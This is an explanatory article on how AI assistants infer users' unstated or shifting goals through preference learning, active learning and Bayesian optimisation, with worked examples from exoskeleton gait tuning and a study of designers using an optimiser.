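# Active learning and Bayesian optimisation for AI assistants whose users' goals are unstated, uncertain or changing

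## How a machine learns what someone wants by asking and trying

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they say, choose and do. An AI assistant needs it whenever its user has not fully described the task, or could not. Preference learning often uses two families of methods, active learning and Bayesian optimisation. In active learning, the assistant chooses which data to ask for so that it can learn a lot from a few answers. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best option when options are slow or expensive to test, for instance because a person has to try each one and judge it.

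Researchers represent the user's goal as a function that scores outcomes. It is called a reward function when the outcomes are sequences of actions and a utility function when they are single options. The assistant does not know this function, so it maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the goals the user might have. A query is anything the assistant does to reduce its uncertainty about the goal, whether it asks a question, offers a pair of options to compare, makes a proposal or runs a trial.

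### Goals that are tacit, unknown or changing

An assistant can lack its user's goal for three quite different reasons, and the cure for one may be useless against another.

Sometimes the user cannot state the goal. A medicinal chemist may recognise a promising molecule on sight but be unable to write a formula that ranks it above the alternatives. *Probabilistic Approaches for Maximally Autonomous AI Assistants*, a doctoral project listed by the European research network ELLIS, concerns users of this kind, who "can recognize solutions once they see them". Limited attention can also keep users from conveying what they want. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen, who steers well clear of the hot stove but does not consistently keep the blade away from people. A robot that took the lesson literally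 would conclude that distance to people hardly matters. A second lesson may well have the same flaw, whereas showing the user two options that differ only in distance to people draws attention to it.

In other cases, the user knows the goal but the assistant doesn't. Someone who writes "book the usual hotel" has one hotel in mind. The assistant could find out which with a single question, so it only has to decide whether the answer is worth interrupting the user.

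A user's goal may also change while the assistant is working. This intent shift makes old evidence misleading, whether or not the user announces it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues tested an assistant on 12 people in two game-like computer environments. They assigned each person a goal because users in earlier informal studies had changed their goals midway. That was a sensible way to test goal inference, but it means the results hold for users whose goals don't change.

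It can be hard for an observer to tell a tacit goal from a changing one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a user who has one fixed reward function but is still finding out what it is, and who chooses according to a current estimate. The model's main assumption is that the user's average error shrinks towards zero over time. This user's choices would appear to drift, much as they would after an intent shift. But the early choices reflected mistakes about a goal the user still has, so an assistant would be wrong to treat them as accurate evidence of a goal the user has abandoned.

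### Where the research programme came from

In the first general account, by Fern and colleagues, an assistant watches someone pursue a goal it cannot observe, infers the goal from the person's actions, and picks the help with the lowest expected loss. Ten years later, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treated the user as a partner who may teach the assistant, not just someone to observe. Researchers now call this model an assistance game.

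Samuel Kaski, a machine-learning researcher at Aalto University and the University of Manchester, approached the subject through the problem of tacit goals. In July 2021 he became one of the first five Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows, with £4.4 million from the state funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). He aimed to overcome AI systems' need for "a detailed specification of the goal before they can help", according to UKRI's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows*. Drug design was the recurring example. Software can generate candidate molecules once it has a precise objective, but chemists find that objective hard to write. If the objective is flawed, the system "will very cleverly produce results we do not want", according to the University of Manchester's *New Human-AI Research Teams could be the future of research* (2021). Kaski has since won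 a European Research Council grant for work on teams of experts whose objectives are often tacit and whose goals shift, according to *A revolution for R&D with the missing link of machine learning*, published by the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), which he directs.

### From evidence to belief

Write *b*(θ) for the probability that the assistant gives to goal θ. When the assistant poses a query *q* and receives an answer *a*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

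$$b_a(\theta)=\frac{P(a\mid q,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a\mid q,\theta')\,b(\theta')}$$

The rule raises or lowers each goal's probability according to how well that goal predicted the answer, and the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. A goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the user does. If the true goal is missing from the assistant's list, the rule will shift probability to whichever wrong goals fit best, and the assistant may become very confident in them.

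The term *P*(*a* | *q*, θ) is the choice model, the assumed link from a goal to the answers a person with that goal would give. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often. For two options *x* and *y*, with utilities *U*, it has a logistic form:

$$P(x\succ y\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[U_\theta(x)-U_\theta(y)]}}$$

The number β is called the "rationality" parameter, a rather loaded name for a measure of how consistently a person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person picks the better option more often, until they pick it almost every time. With β = 1, people choose an option that is one point better 73% of the time, and one that is two points better 88% of the time.

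The value of β can greatly change what an assistant concludes from one choice. Suppose an assistant gives goal A a probability of 0.6 and goal B 0.4, and the user picks *x* over *y*. Option *x* is two points better than *y* under A and one point worse under B. The choice raises the probability of A to 0.83 if β = 1, and to above 0.99 if β = 5. If the user has goal B and picked *x* by mistake, the assistant with β = 5 is now almost certain of the wrong goal.

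In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that setting the rationality parameter β too high in simulated navigation tasks damaged the learned reward function much more than setting it too low. They explain that when a person makes a poor choice, the probability that the model gives to that choice under the true goal falls exponentially as β rises, so the choice counts more heavily against that goal. When a person never errs, the true goal remains a best-fitting explanation at any β, and setting β too low does less harm.

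An assistant also cannot estimate β from choices alone, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function. Ghosal and colleagues asked a person to give feedback according to a known reward function, then fitted β to that feedback. In simulation, five responses for each of four such functions were enough for the estimated β to perform about as well as the true one.

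A more serious objection is that people often make errors in a consistent direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Linda problem from psychology. Told that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, most people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first can't be more likely than the second. A low β predicts scattered answers, but here most people make the same mistake. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each recorded choice was to reflect a bias, and they lowered β for the suspect ones. Trained on data with three biased labels for every sound one, their model picked the unbiased answer more often than a model trained in the ordinary way. However, they built those labels from test sets of known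 biases and tuned the bias detector on 20 examples of each, so the method depends on knowing which biases to expect.

The same choice model covers much more than comparisons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, some of them unstated. Someone who demonstrates a task has chosen one path among all those they could have shown. Someone who shoves a robot's arm has chosen that shove over other shoves and over leaving the arm alone. The assistant has to map each option to a robot behaviour and apply the formula with all the options in the denominator. This lets it learn from many kinds of behaviour, but it must guess what the options were. For example, a person who leaves the kitchen light on may like it on, or may not have noticed the switch.

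Bayes' rule as written above also assumes that the goal doesn't change. If two goals, A and B, start at even odds and answers are right 80% of the time, each answer for A multiplies the odds on A by four, so five of them make the odds 1,024 to 1. If the user then switches to B, five contrary answers only bring the assistant back to even odds. If the assistant instead allows a 5% chance of a switch between one answer and the next, its confidence in A levels off at about 98%, and two contrary answers are enough to make B more likely. But somebody has to choose that 5%, and setting it too high makes the assistant discard things that are still true.

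### Learning, finding and acting

Working systems mix active learning, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning, which have different goals. For a coffee machine with several hundred settings and one drinker, pure active learning aims to build an accurate picture of the drinker's taste, so comparing two bad cups can be an excellent query if it teaches something. Bayesian optimisation aims to find one good cup, and the search can end without anyone learning how the bad cups rank. It fits a probabilistic model of how good the untried settings are, often a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every untried setting). An acquisition function then scores each setting to pick the next trial, usually by balancing a high estimate against high uncertainty. Reinforcement learning aims to act well over many steps when each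 action changes what is possible later, as with a robot that has to fetch the beans, heat the water and have the cup ready by eight.

The standard model for acting over many steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or cost for every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the whole state, so it uses observations to form a belief about the current state and acts on that belief.

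Fern and colleagues treated the user's goal as a hidden part of the state. Their assistant observed the kitchen and the cook's actions but not which dish the cook had in mind. After each action it updated its belief about the dish by Bayes' rule, starting from a choice model much like the one above. Solving such a POMDP exactly is feasible only for the simplest tasks, so they scored each helpful action by how good it would be if the goal were known, then averaged the scores over the assistant's belief about the possible goals. An assistant built this way never asks a question. Fern and colleagues argued that in many settings it doesn't need to, because people's actions soon reveal their goals, and their assistant did substantially reduce the participants' effort.

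Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, later proved a bound that explains part of this success. At each step their assistant offers one action, which the user accepts if it suits the goal and otherwise ignores without penalty. The assistant chooses the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. Every rejection then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the expected number of rejections cannot exceed the entropy of the initial belief, which measures uncertainty in bits. With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is three bits, so the expected number of rejections is at most three. The guarantee holds only if the user is competent, the goal is on the list and does not change during the episode, and wrong suggestions do no harm.

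### The assistance game

In the model of Fern and colleagues the user is part of the environment, like the weather. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the user a player. An assistance game consists of

- a set of world states, with probabilities for how the actions of human and robot change them;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which the actual one, θ, is visible only to the human;
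- a single reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
- a starting distribution over states and parameters that both players know, and a discount factor for later rewards.

The robot and the human receive the same reward, so the robot benefits from learning θ and the human benefits from teaching the robot. Neither has a reason to deceive the other.

One of their examples, about office supplies, shows why teaching a robot can differ from doing the job well. The human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to this human and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that starts with no idea of the preference and takes this as expert behaviour infers only that the human prefers paperclips, so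 it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04, the robot infers that the human values the two almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that learns only by watching people work as if it were absent would miss this gain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP in which the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. That belief depends on how the robot expects the human to behave, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies as distinctive of these games. Two paperclips from a user who is teaching the robot indicate a clear preference, but they may reflect only a very slight one if the user is ignoring the robot. In practice, designers fix a model of the user in advance and compute the best response to it, so the assistant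 is only as good as that model. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero* for a building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

The original definition keeps θ fixed. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax this in a repeated game where the user's preference may change every round. The assistant sees the user's action and, afterwards, the reward, but never the preference. Their benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight. They give efficient algorithms for both players that, over many rounds, earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the benchmark earns. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. The guarantee requires the sequence of preferences to be set before play begins,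 so it doesn't cover a user whose tastes respond to the assistant's suggestions. If later preferences may depend on earlier rounds, they prove that there are fundamental limits to what an assistant can learn.

### What a question is worth

Two quantities compete for the job of choosing the next query. Expected information gain measures how much a query should reduce uncertainty about the goal. With the entropy of a belief written as *H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(θ) log₂ *b*(θ), it is

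$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(b)-\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[H(b_a)\big]$$

where the average runs over the answers the assistant expects. As *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) points out, this equals the mutual information between the answer and the goal. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the criterion in 1956 for comparing experiments whose purpose, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* puts it, "is simply to gain knowledge about a phenomenon". Decisions were not part of his rationale, according to *Optimal experimental design* (2024); a decision-theoretic justification followed in 1979.

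Value of information measures how much a query should improve what the assistant does next. If *x* ranges over the actions open to the assistant,

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\max_x \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b_a}U_\theta(x)\Big]-\max_x \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}U_\theta(x)$$

The first term is the expected result of acting after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected result of acting now. The difference is never negative before subtracting the burden of asking, because an assistant with a sound user model can always ignore the answer.

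Suppose a user's request has two readings, A and B. Acting on the right one is worth 10 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. The only change in the last row of the table is that acting on A when the user meant B does damage, so it is worth −50.

| Initial probability of A | Answer | Acting now | Acting after the answer | Value of information | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | always right | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0.97 bits |
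| 0.6 | right 80% of the time | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 bits |
| 0.9 | right 80% of the time | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.10 bits |
| 0.9, costly mistake | right 80% of the time | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 bits |

If the assistant starts with a 0.6 probability that the user wants A, an answer of "B" that is right 80% of the time lowers that probability to about 0.27, and the assistant changes course. If it starts at 0.9, the same answer lowers the probability only to 0.69. The assistant would then act on A whatever the user answered, so the question is worth nothing, even though it provides a tenth of a bit of information. When acting on A would be a serious mistake if the user wanted B, the probabilities and the information gain stay the same, but the answer "B" now changes what the assistant does, so the question is worth 3.

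In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue that information gain ignores both the reward at stake and the burden a question places on the user, and can lead an assistant to ask questions irrelevant to the task. In experimental design, *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) replaces information gain with a "decision utility gain". Information gain is still a reasonable guide when the assistant will face many unforeseeable decisions, as when it is learning a person's general taste.

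An assistant that calculates the value of information only one question ahead can miss questions that are useful together. In the third row of the table, one more answer is worth nothing, so such an assistant never asks for it. But two independent answers are together worth 0.28, because both could be "B", which would lower the probability of A to 0.36 and change the action.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have their assistant ask only if the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the user's effort in reading and replying, exceeds the value of acting at once. In the second row, a question is worth asking if that effort is 1 but not if it is 3. They also allow for users who can correct the assistant after it has acted, which may reverse the decision. If A starts with a probability of 0.6 and correcting a wrong action takes an effort of 1, acting on A immediately yields 9.6 on average,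 since the correction is needed four times in ten. Asking a question that takes the same effort and gets a perfect answer yields 9.

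## Tuning an exoskeleton's walk from pairwise choices

A lower-body exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn over the hips and legs. The Atalante, made by the company Wandercraft, has 12 powered joints and can walk for people who have lost the use of their legs. Engineers can compute stable gaits for it at many step lengths and cadences, but nobody has a formula for how comfortable each gait will be. Because the Atalante does the walking itself, engineers can't tune it by reducing the energy the wearer burns, as researchers often do with other exoskeletons. Wearers can't name their best step length either, since walking in the machine is unlike ordinary walking, but they can try two gaits and say which felt better.

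*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gave its name to searching for the best option using only such comparisons. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to the Atalante with an algorithm called COSPAR. The algorithm maintains a probabilistic estimate of how comfortable each gait would be and uses it to pick the next gait. The wearer compares that gait with the previous one, and the algorithm updates its estimate.

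### From one comparison to a belief about comfort

Let *f*(*x*) be the comfort of gait *x* to one particular wearer. COSPAR starts from a Gaussian process prior, which treats the comfort values of all the gaits as jointly Gaussian with mean zero. A function called the kernel sets how strongly any two of them are correlated. The usual choice is the squared exponential:

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

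Under this prior, gaits much closer together than the length scale ℓ are almost equally comfortable, while the comfort levels of gaits several length scales apart are nearly unrelated. The algorithm can therefore use one answer to learn about nearby gaits that nobody has tried.

The choice model assumes that the wearer's impression of a walk is its true comfort plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and that the wearer picks the walk with the better impression. This gives the probit likelihood:

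$$P(x\succ x'\mid f)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The curve has nearly the same shape as the logistic one in the previous section, and a small σ corresponds to a large β.

Multiplying the prior by these likelihoods gives the posterior, the updated belief, but the result is no longer Gaussian and has no convenient formula. COSPAR therefore uses the Laplace approximation. It finds the single most probable set of comfort values and fits a Gaussian around it that matches the curvature of the posterior at that point. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, write out the calculation. With *K* for the matrix of prior covariances and *z*ₙ for the fraction inside Φ in the *n*th comparison, the most probable values are

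$$\hat f=\arg\max_f\Big[\sum_n\log\Phi(z_n)-\tfrac12 f^{\top}K^{-1}f\Big]$$

The sum rewards comfort values that explain the answers, and the last term penalises values that the prior considers unlikely.

Suppose there are three gaits, with steps of 10, 13 and 16 cm. The prior variance is 1 and the length scale is 3 cm, so the correlation is 0.61 between neighbouring gaits and 0.14 between the shortest and longest. Let √2σ = 1. The wearer tries 10 cm, then 13 cm, and prefers 13.

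The difference in comfort between 13 and 10 cm, *d*, has a prior variance of 2 × (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.79. Setting the derivative of the expression above to zero gives *d* = 0.79 φ(*d*)/Φ(*d*), where φ is the normal density, which has the solution *d* ≈ 0.43. The estimate for 13 cm therefore rises to 0.21 and that for 10 cm falls to −0.21. The choice also changes the estimate for 16 cm through the kernel.

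| Step length | Estimated comfort, before | Estimated comfort, after | Standard deviation, after | Chance of having the highest comfort, before | Chance of having the highest comfort, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0 | −0.21 | 0.97 | 38% | 20% |
| 13 cm | 0 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 23% | 33% |
| 16 cm | 0 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 38% | 47% |

The untried gait now has the highest estimate, because comfort rose from 10 to 13 cm and the model predicts that it will rise a little further. The standard deviations are still close to 1, because one comparison gives only a hint about the order of the gaits and very little information about how comfortable any of them is.

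### Choosing the next walk

COSPAR picks the next gait by Thompson sampling. It draws one complete comfort function at random from the posterior and runs whichever gait is best in that draw. In the example, it would choose 16 cm with 47% probability (last column of the table). As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and the algorithm runs more of its trials near the favourite gait.

A pairwise comparison gives at most one bit of information, so COSPAR also accepts "coactive" feedback, in which the wearer suggests an improvement. A wearer who has just walked with 13 cm steps might ask for longer ones. In the Atalante trials, "longer" meant 2 cm longer and "slightly longer" meant 1 cm. COSPAR records a request for longer steps as a preference for 15 cm over 13 cm, although the wearer has never walked with 15 cm steps. It can give these hypothetical preferences less weight than real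 ones. In simulations on 100 random comfort functions, adding coactive feedback improved the results under every setting that Tucker and colleagues tried.

Other acquisition functions choose both options as a pair. González and colleagues pointed out a problem with choosing the pair whose outcome is least predictable. If two gaits are equally comfortable, the wearer's answers will split evenly however often the gaits are compared, so the rule would keep selecting them. The researchers instead measured uncertainty about the win probability itself, because that uncertainty shrinks with data. Their best method used Thompson sampling to choose the first option, then chose the opponent whose chance of winning was most uncertain. It needed far fewer comparisons than methods that treat every option as unrelated to its neighbours.

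A newer rule called EUBO picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility, E[max{*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)}]. After the update above, 13 against 16 cm scores 0.59, 10 against 16 scores 0.54, and repeating 10 against 13 scores 0.35. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review by Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), reports that Thompson sampling has fallen behind such rules. The knowledge gradient is closer to the value of information in the previous section, since it measures how much an answer is expected to raise the estimated value of the best option. Researchers had thought it intractable to calculate for comparisons until Wu and Gardner (2026) derived an exact formula in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*. The knowledge gradient often beat existing rules on benchmark problems, though they also describe a case where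 it does poorly.

### The Atalante trials

Three able-bodied people took part in the first COSPAR experiment. The algorithm searched 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm, spaced so that wearers could tell adjacent lengths apart. Each person did 20 trials and decided when to end each walk. Tucker and colleagues asked wearers to compare each walk only with the previous one, because people had difficulty remembering more than two at once. After five trials the algorithm had narrowed the search to a fairly small range, and the three wearers ended with similar but distinct favourite step lengths. One of them then did two more 20-trial searches, one over step length and duration and the other over step length and width.

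To check the results, each wearer walked again with the gaits the model rated highest, average and lowest, and ranked them without knowing which was which. The rankings matched the model's in all five searches. A random ranking would match one time in six, so this is decent evidence that the model had learned each person's broad preferences. It is much weaker evidence that the model had found the best gait, because the test didn't compare the top-rated gait with similar ones.

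COSPAR didn't scale well. Six gait parameters with ten values each give a million gaits, and so a covariance matrix with a million rows. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this with LINECOSPAR, in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*. Each round, LINECOSPAR draws a line in a random direction through the gait currently estimated to be best, and updates the posterior only for points on that line and gaits already in the data. By the thirtieth trial, the data add at most 58 gaits to the points on the line, however many parameters there are. LINECOSPAR also replaces the probit curve with the logistic one, which worked better in their tests.

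Six able-bodied volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton tried LINECOSPAR. It searched step length, duration, width and height, plus the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Each person did 30 trials in about an hour. The experimenters then began a test phase, without announcing it, in which the wearer compared the chosen gait with four random ones. Four people preferred the chosen gait every time, one preferred it three times, and one only once.

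That makes 20 wins out of 24 against random gaits, which a good gait ought to beat. The search apparently failed for the sixth person, since random gaits won three times out of four. Thirty trials may be too few for six parameters when a wearer's answers are noisy.

The trials also gave a reason to tune for each person, since a single comfort formula would have served at least one wearer badly. Tucker and colleagues tested whether simple measures of how a gait keeps the wearer balanced could predict the wearers' choices. A measure that favours dynamic stability, in which the body stays upright partly by moving, predicted every recorded choice of two wearers but only one in eight of a third wearer's. A measure that favours static stability predicted all of that third wearer's choices.

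### Later exoskeleton studies

Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, used a lighter device that helps healthy people walk. They varied six features of the push it gives at the hip: the strength of the peak, its timing and the time taken to reach it, for both the backward and the forward swing of the thigh. Eight people each made 12 comparisons on a treadmill, walking for 20 seconds with each option, or about eight minutes of assisted walking per person.

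Ramella and colleagues needed so few answers partly because they used a much simpler model than a Gaussian process. Their reward function is a weighted sum of the six features, and the algorithm chose its queries from 40 random torque profiles. A weighted sum can represent "earlier is better" but not "15% of the gait cycle is ideal, and 10% and 20% are worse", because its maximum always lies at one end of each feature's range. They list this linearity among their limitations.

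In a later round, the participants compared their learned profile with altered versions of it. Most still chose their own, but this check failed for four of the eight when the rise times were altered. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people care less about rise time once the peak is right. Twelve answers and a linear reward may also not have been enough to learn what these four people wanted. A physical measurement supports the broader result, because the profiles people chose wasted less of the device's power working against their movement than the ones they rejected.

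*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents a method that learns from each wearer during use. Learning from many people in advance is another way to save effort, but the paper rejects it for rehabilitation because collecting large amounts of preference data there is impractical.

Comfort may also depend on the situation. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) reports on nine healthy adults who used an ankle device at several walking speeds or an elbow device while lifting loads. They rated each setting and compared pairs of settings. When a comparison contradicted the ratings, they repeated both until the conflict disappeared. The researchers fixed the sequence of settings in advance and compared the learning strategies afterwards on the recorded answers. The study therefore compares the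 strategies' predictions fairly, but it cannot show how any strategy would perform with contradictory answers or whether it would choose good trials for a live wearer.

### More parameters, and trials that fail

Six parameters is a modest number. The great majority of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed tuned fewer than ten, though most of those studies used numerical scores instead of comparisons. For exoskeletons, the obstacle to tuning more is partly physical. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey, notes that few studies optimise complex control policies from preferences, because it is hard to apply two kinds of assistance to a person in exactly the same state.

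Menn and colleagues addressed the computational side by searching locally. Their most robust method keeps a region around the best option so far, enlarging it after a run of wins and shrinking it after a run of losses. In simulation, local methods like this did better than global search on problems with many parameters and steep peaks, and worse on very smooth ones. They also tuned simulated walking robots with 33 and 102 parameters. Each search began from the best of several hundred random attempts and had a budget of ten trials per parameter. For the larger robot, that is over a thousand trials, more than any wearer could complete. The comparisons came from noisy numerical scores, so the experiment shows that the search works in high dimensions, but not whether a person could supply enough answers.

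In some trials, the robot falls over or the person stops the test. A plain comparison records a fall as an ordinary loss, so the model may still favour similar settings. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) lets the user report such a failure, or a result they strongly dislike, as a "crash". Its algorithm, CrashPBO, then adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed setting loses to every setting that has succeeded. This sharply lowers the model's estimate for settings near the crash, so the search moves elsewhere.

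On synthetic problems where about half of all settings failed, this reduced the share of crashed trials from 30% to 11% and gave slightly better final results. On a real pendulum that had to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 attempts failed, compared with 8 of 20 without crash reports. Three people also tuned a small quadcopter's backflip in 15 trials each. Each person had two or three crashes and ended up with a different flip.

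Two or three crashes are too many for a person in an exoskeleton, and CrashPBO doesn't guarantee safety because it needs failures to learn from. The Atalante trials protected users differently, by letting the algorithm choose only from gaits that engineers had already computed to be stable.

The same simulations also tested which earlier option each new one should be compared with. Comparing it with the best so far gave better results and fewer crashes than COSPAR's method of comparing it with the last one tried. In simulation, this doesn't require repeating the best option, but a wearer would probably have to walk with it again to remember how it felt, which uses up a trial.

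### How many comparisons it takes

A comparison carries less information than a numerical score, so one might expect the search to need many more of them. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, proved that, in order of magnitude, it does not. They measure performance by regret. If *x** is the best option and the algorithm compares *x*ₜ with *x*ₜ′ at step *t*, the regret after *T* comparisons is

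$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(x^*\succ x_t)+P(x^*\succ x_t')-1}{2}$$

A comparison adds nothing to the regret if both options are as good as the best option, *x**, and adds more the more reliably the user would have preferred *x** to them. The algorithm's regret grows no faster than √(Γ(*T*)*T*), apart from logarithmic factors, with high probability and once *T* is large enough. Γ(*T*) is the most information that *T* queries could yield under the chosen kernel. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation with numerical scores has a bound of the same form.

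Earlier bounds for comparisons were much worse because some pairs are lopsided. If one gait wins nearly every time, the answers give almost no information about how much better it is. One earlier bound included a penalty for this equal to the square of a constant that exceeds 22,000 when utilities range from −5 to 5. In each round, the new algorithm compares the pairs with the greatest uncertainty, then discards every option that is unlikely to be the best. The remaining options are close in quality, so later comparisons are informative.

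The result assumes that the utility function is fixed, belongs to the family of functions defined by a known kernel, and has a known limit on its complexity. It also assumes that answers follow the logistic choice model. Kayal and colleagues say that their comparison with the best possible rate for numerical scores is informal, because that rate assumes Gaussian noise and the logistic model implies a different kind of noise.

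"The same order" also leaves out constant factors, which matter a great deal to someone limited to 30 trials. The bound does show how the number of comparisons grows as ε shrinks, where ε is the amount by which the user's chance of preferring *x** to the final choice exceeds one half. With a squared exponential kernel, halving ε takes about four times as many comparisons. With a rougher Matérn kernel, the number grows as 1/ε^(2+*d*/ν), where *d* is the number of parameters and ν measures smoothness. For six parameters and ν = 2.5, halving ε takes about 21 times as many.

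### One fixed taste and independent noise

All these methods multiply the likelihoods of the answers, which is valid only if the errors are independent. *DT-PBO* (2025), which replaces the Gaussian process with a readable decision tree, explicitly states the standard assumption that all answers are equally noisy and independent.

The exoskeleton protocol does not quite fit this assumption. In COSPAR, a wearer compares walk 7 with walk 6, and then walk 8 with walk 7. The model gives walk 7 fresh noise in each comparison, but the wearer did it only once. If they stumbled, the model counts that one bad impression against the gait as two separate pieces of evidence. CrashPBO goes further and records a single crash after ten successes as ten independent defeats. This is deliberate and useful if the setting is dangerous, but it penalises a good setting just as heavily for a crash caused by bad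 luck. People can also contradict themselves in ways that no amount of independent noise describes.

A smaller problem is that LINECOSPAR added nothing to its data when a wearer of the Atalante had no preference between two gaits. That answer is useful because it suggests that the two gaits are about equally comfortable.

The methods also assume that *f* stays the same from the first trial to the last. LINECOSPAR's volunteers were in their first hour of using an exoskeleton, so they were learning to walk in it while the algorithm was learning their preferences. If each walk feels slightly easier than the one before because of practice, the newer gait in every pair has an advantage unrelated to its settings. Because the algorithm always compares the current walk with the previous one, it attributes the improvement to the gait's settings. Tucker and colleagues listed changing preferences as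 future research, along with trials on people with paraplegia, whose preferences probably differ from those of the able-bodied volunteers.

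## Designers who let an optimiser propose designs

Designers may well mind an algorithm choosing what to try next, because that choice is a large part of their job, whereas someone wearing an exoskeleton has little reason to mind an algorithm picking the next gait. *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) compared novice designers who ran their own search with others who tested whatever Bayesian optimisation proposed.

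Their task was to tune a virtual hand. The Go-Go technique lets people in virtual reality touch things beyond their reach by stretching the virtual arm. Up to a threshold distance *D* from the shoulder, the virtual hand stays with the real one. Past the threshold, a real hand at distance *r* puts the virtual hand at distance

$$r+k\,(r-D)^2$$

The designers had to set *D*, *k*, the strength of a vibration that signals contact, and the point at which the vibration starts. The aim was to touch targets quickly without overshooting.

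Twenty designers worked with sliders for up to an hour. They could try any setting informally, or run a formal test of 36 touches to measure its average speed and overshoot. The other 20 had no control over the search. The optimiser proposed 40 settings, the first ten at random, and the designer ran the formal test on every one. After all 40 tests, the designer picked three from the settings with the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

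| Average per designer | Designer led | Optimiser led | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot of final designs | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm | Yes |
| Time per touch with final designs | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms | No |
| Time spent designing | 52 minutes | 78 minutes | Not reported |
| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Overall workload | 57.6 | 49.6 | No |
| Support for creativity | 75.3 | 65.4 | Yes |

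The optimiser group's designs overshot by about a third less than the slider group's and were about as fast. Practice may account for some of that advantage, since the designers tested the designs themselves. Designers in the optimiser group made 1,440 formally scored touches, against about 450 in the slider group, although the slider group also tried some 259 settings informally. The optimiser covered around 1.5 times as much of the design space with 40 settings as the slider group's designers did with an average of 271. Some of the slider group admitted they had spent most of their time fine-tuning and left many alternatives untried.

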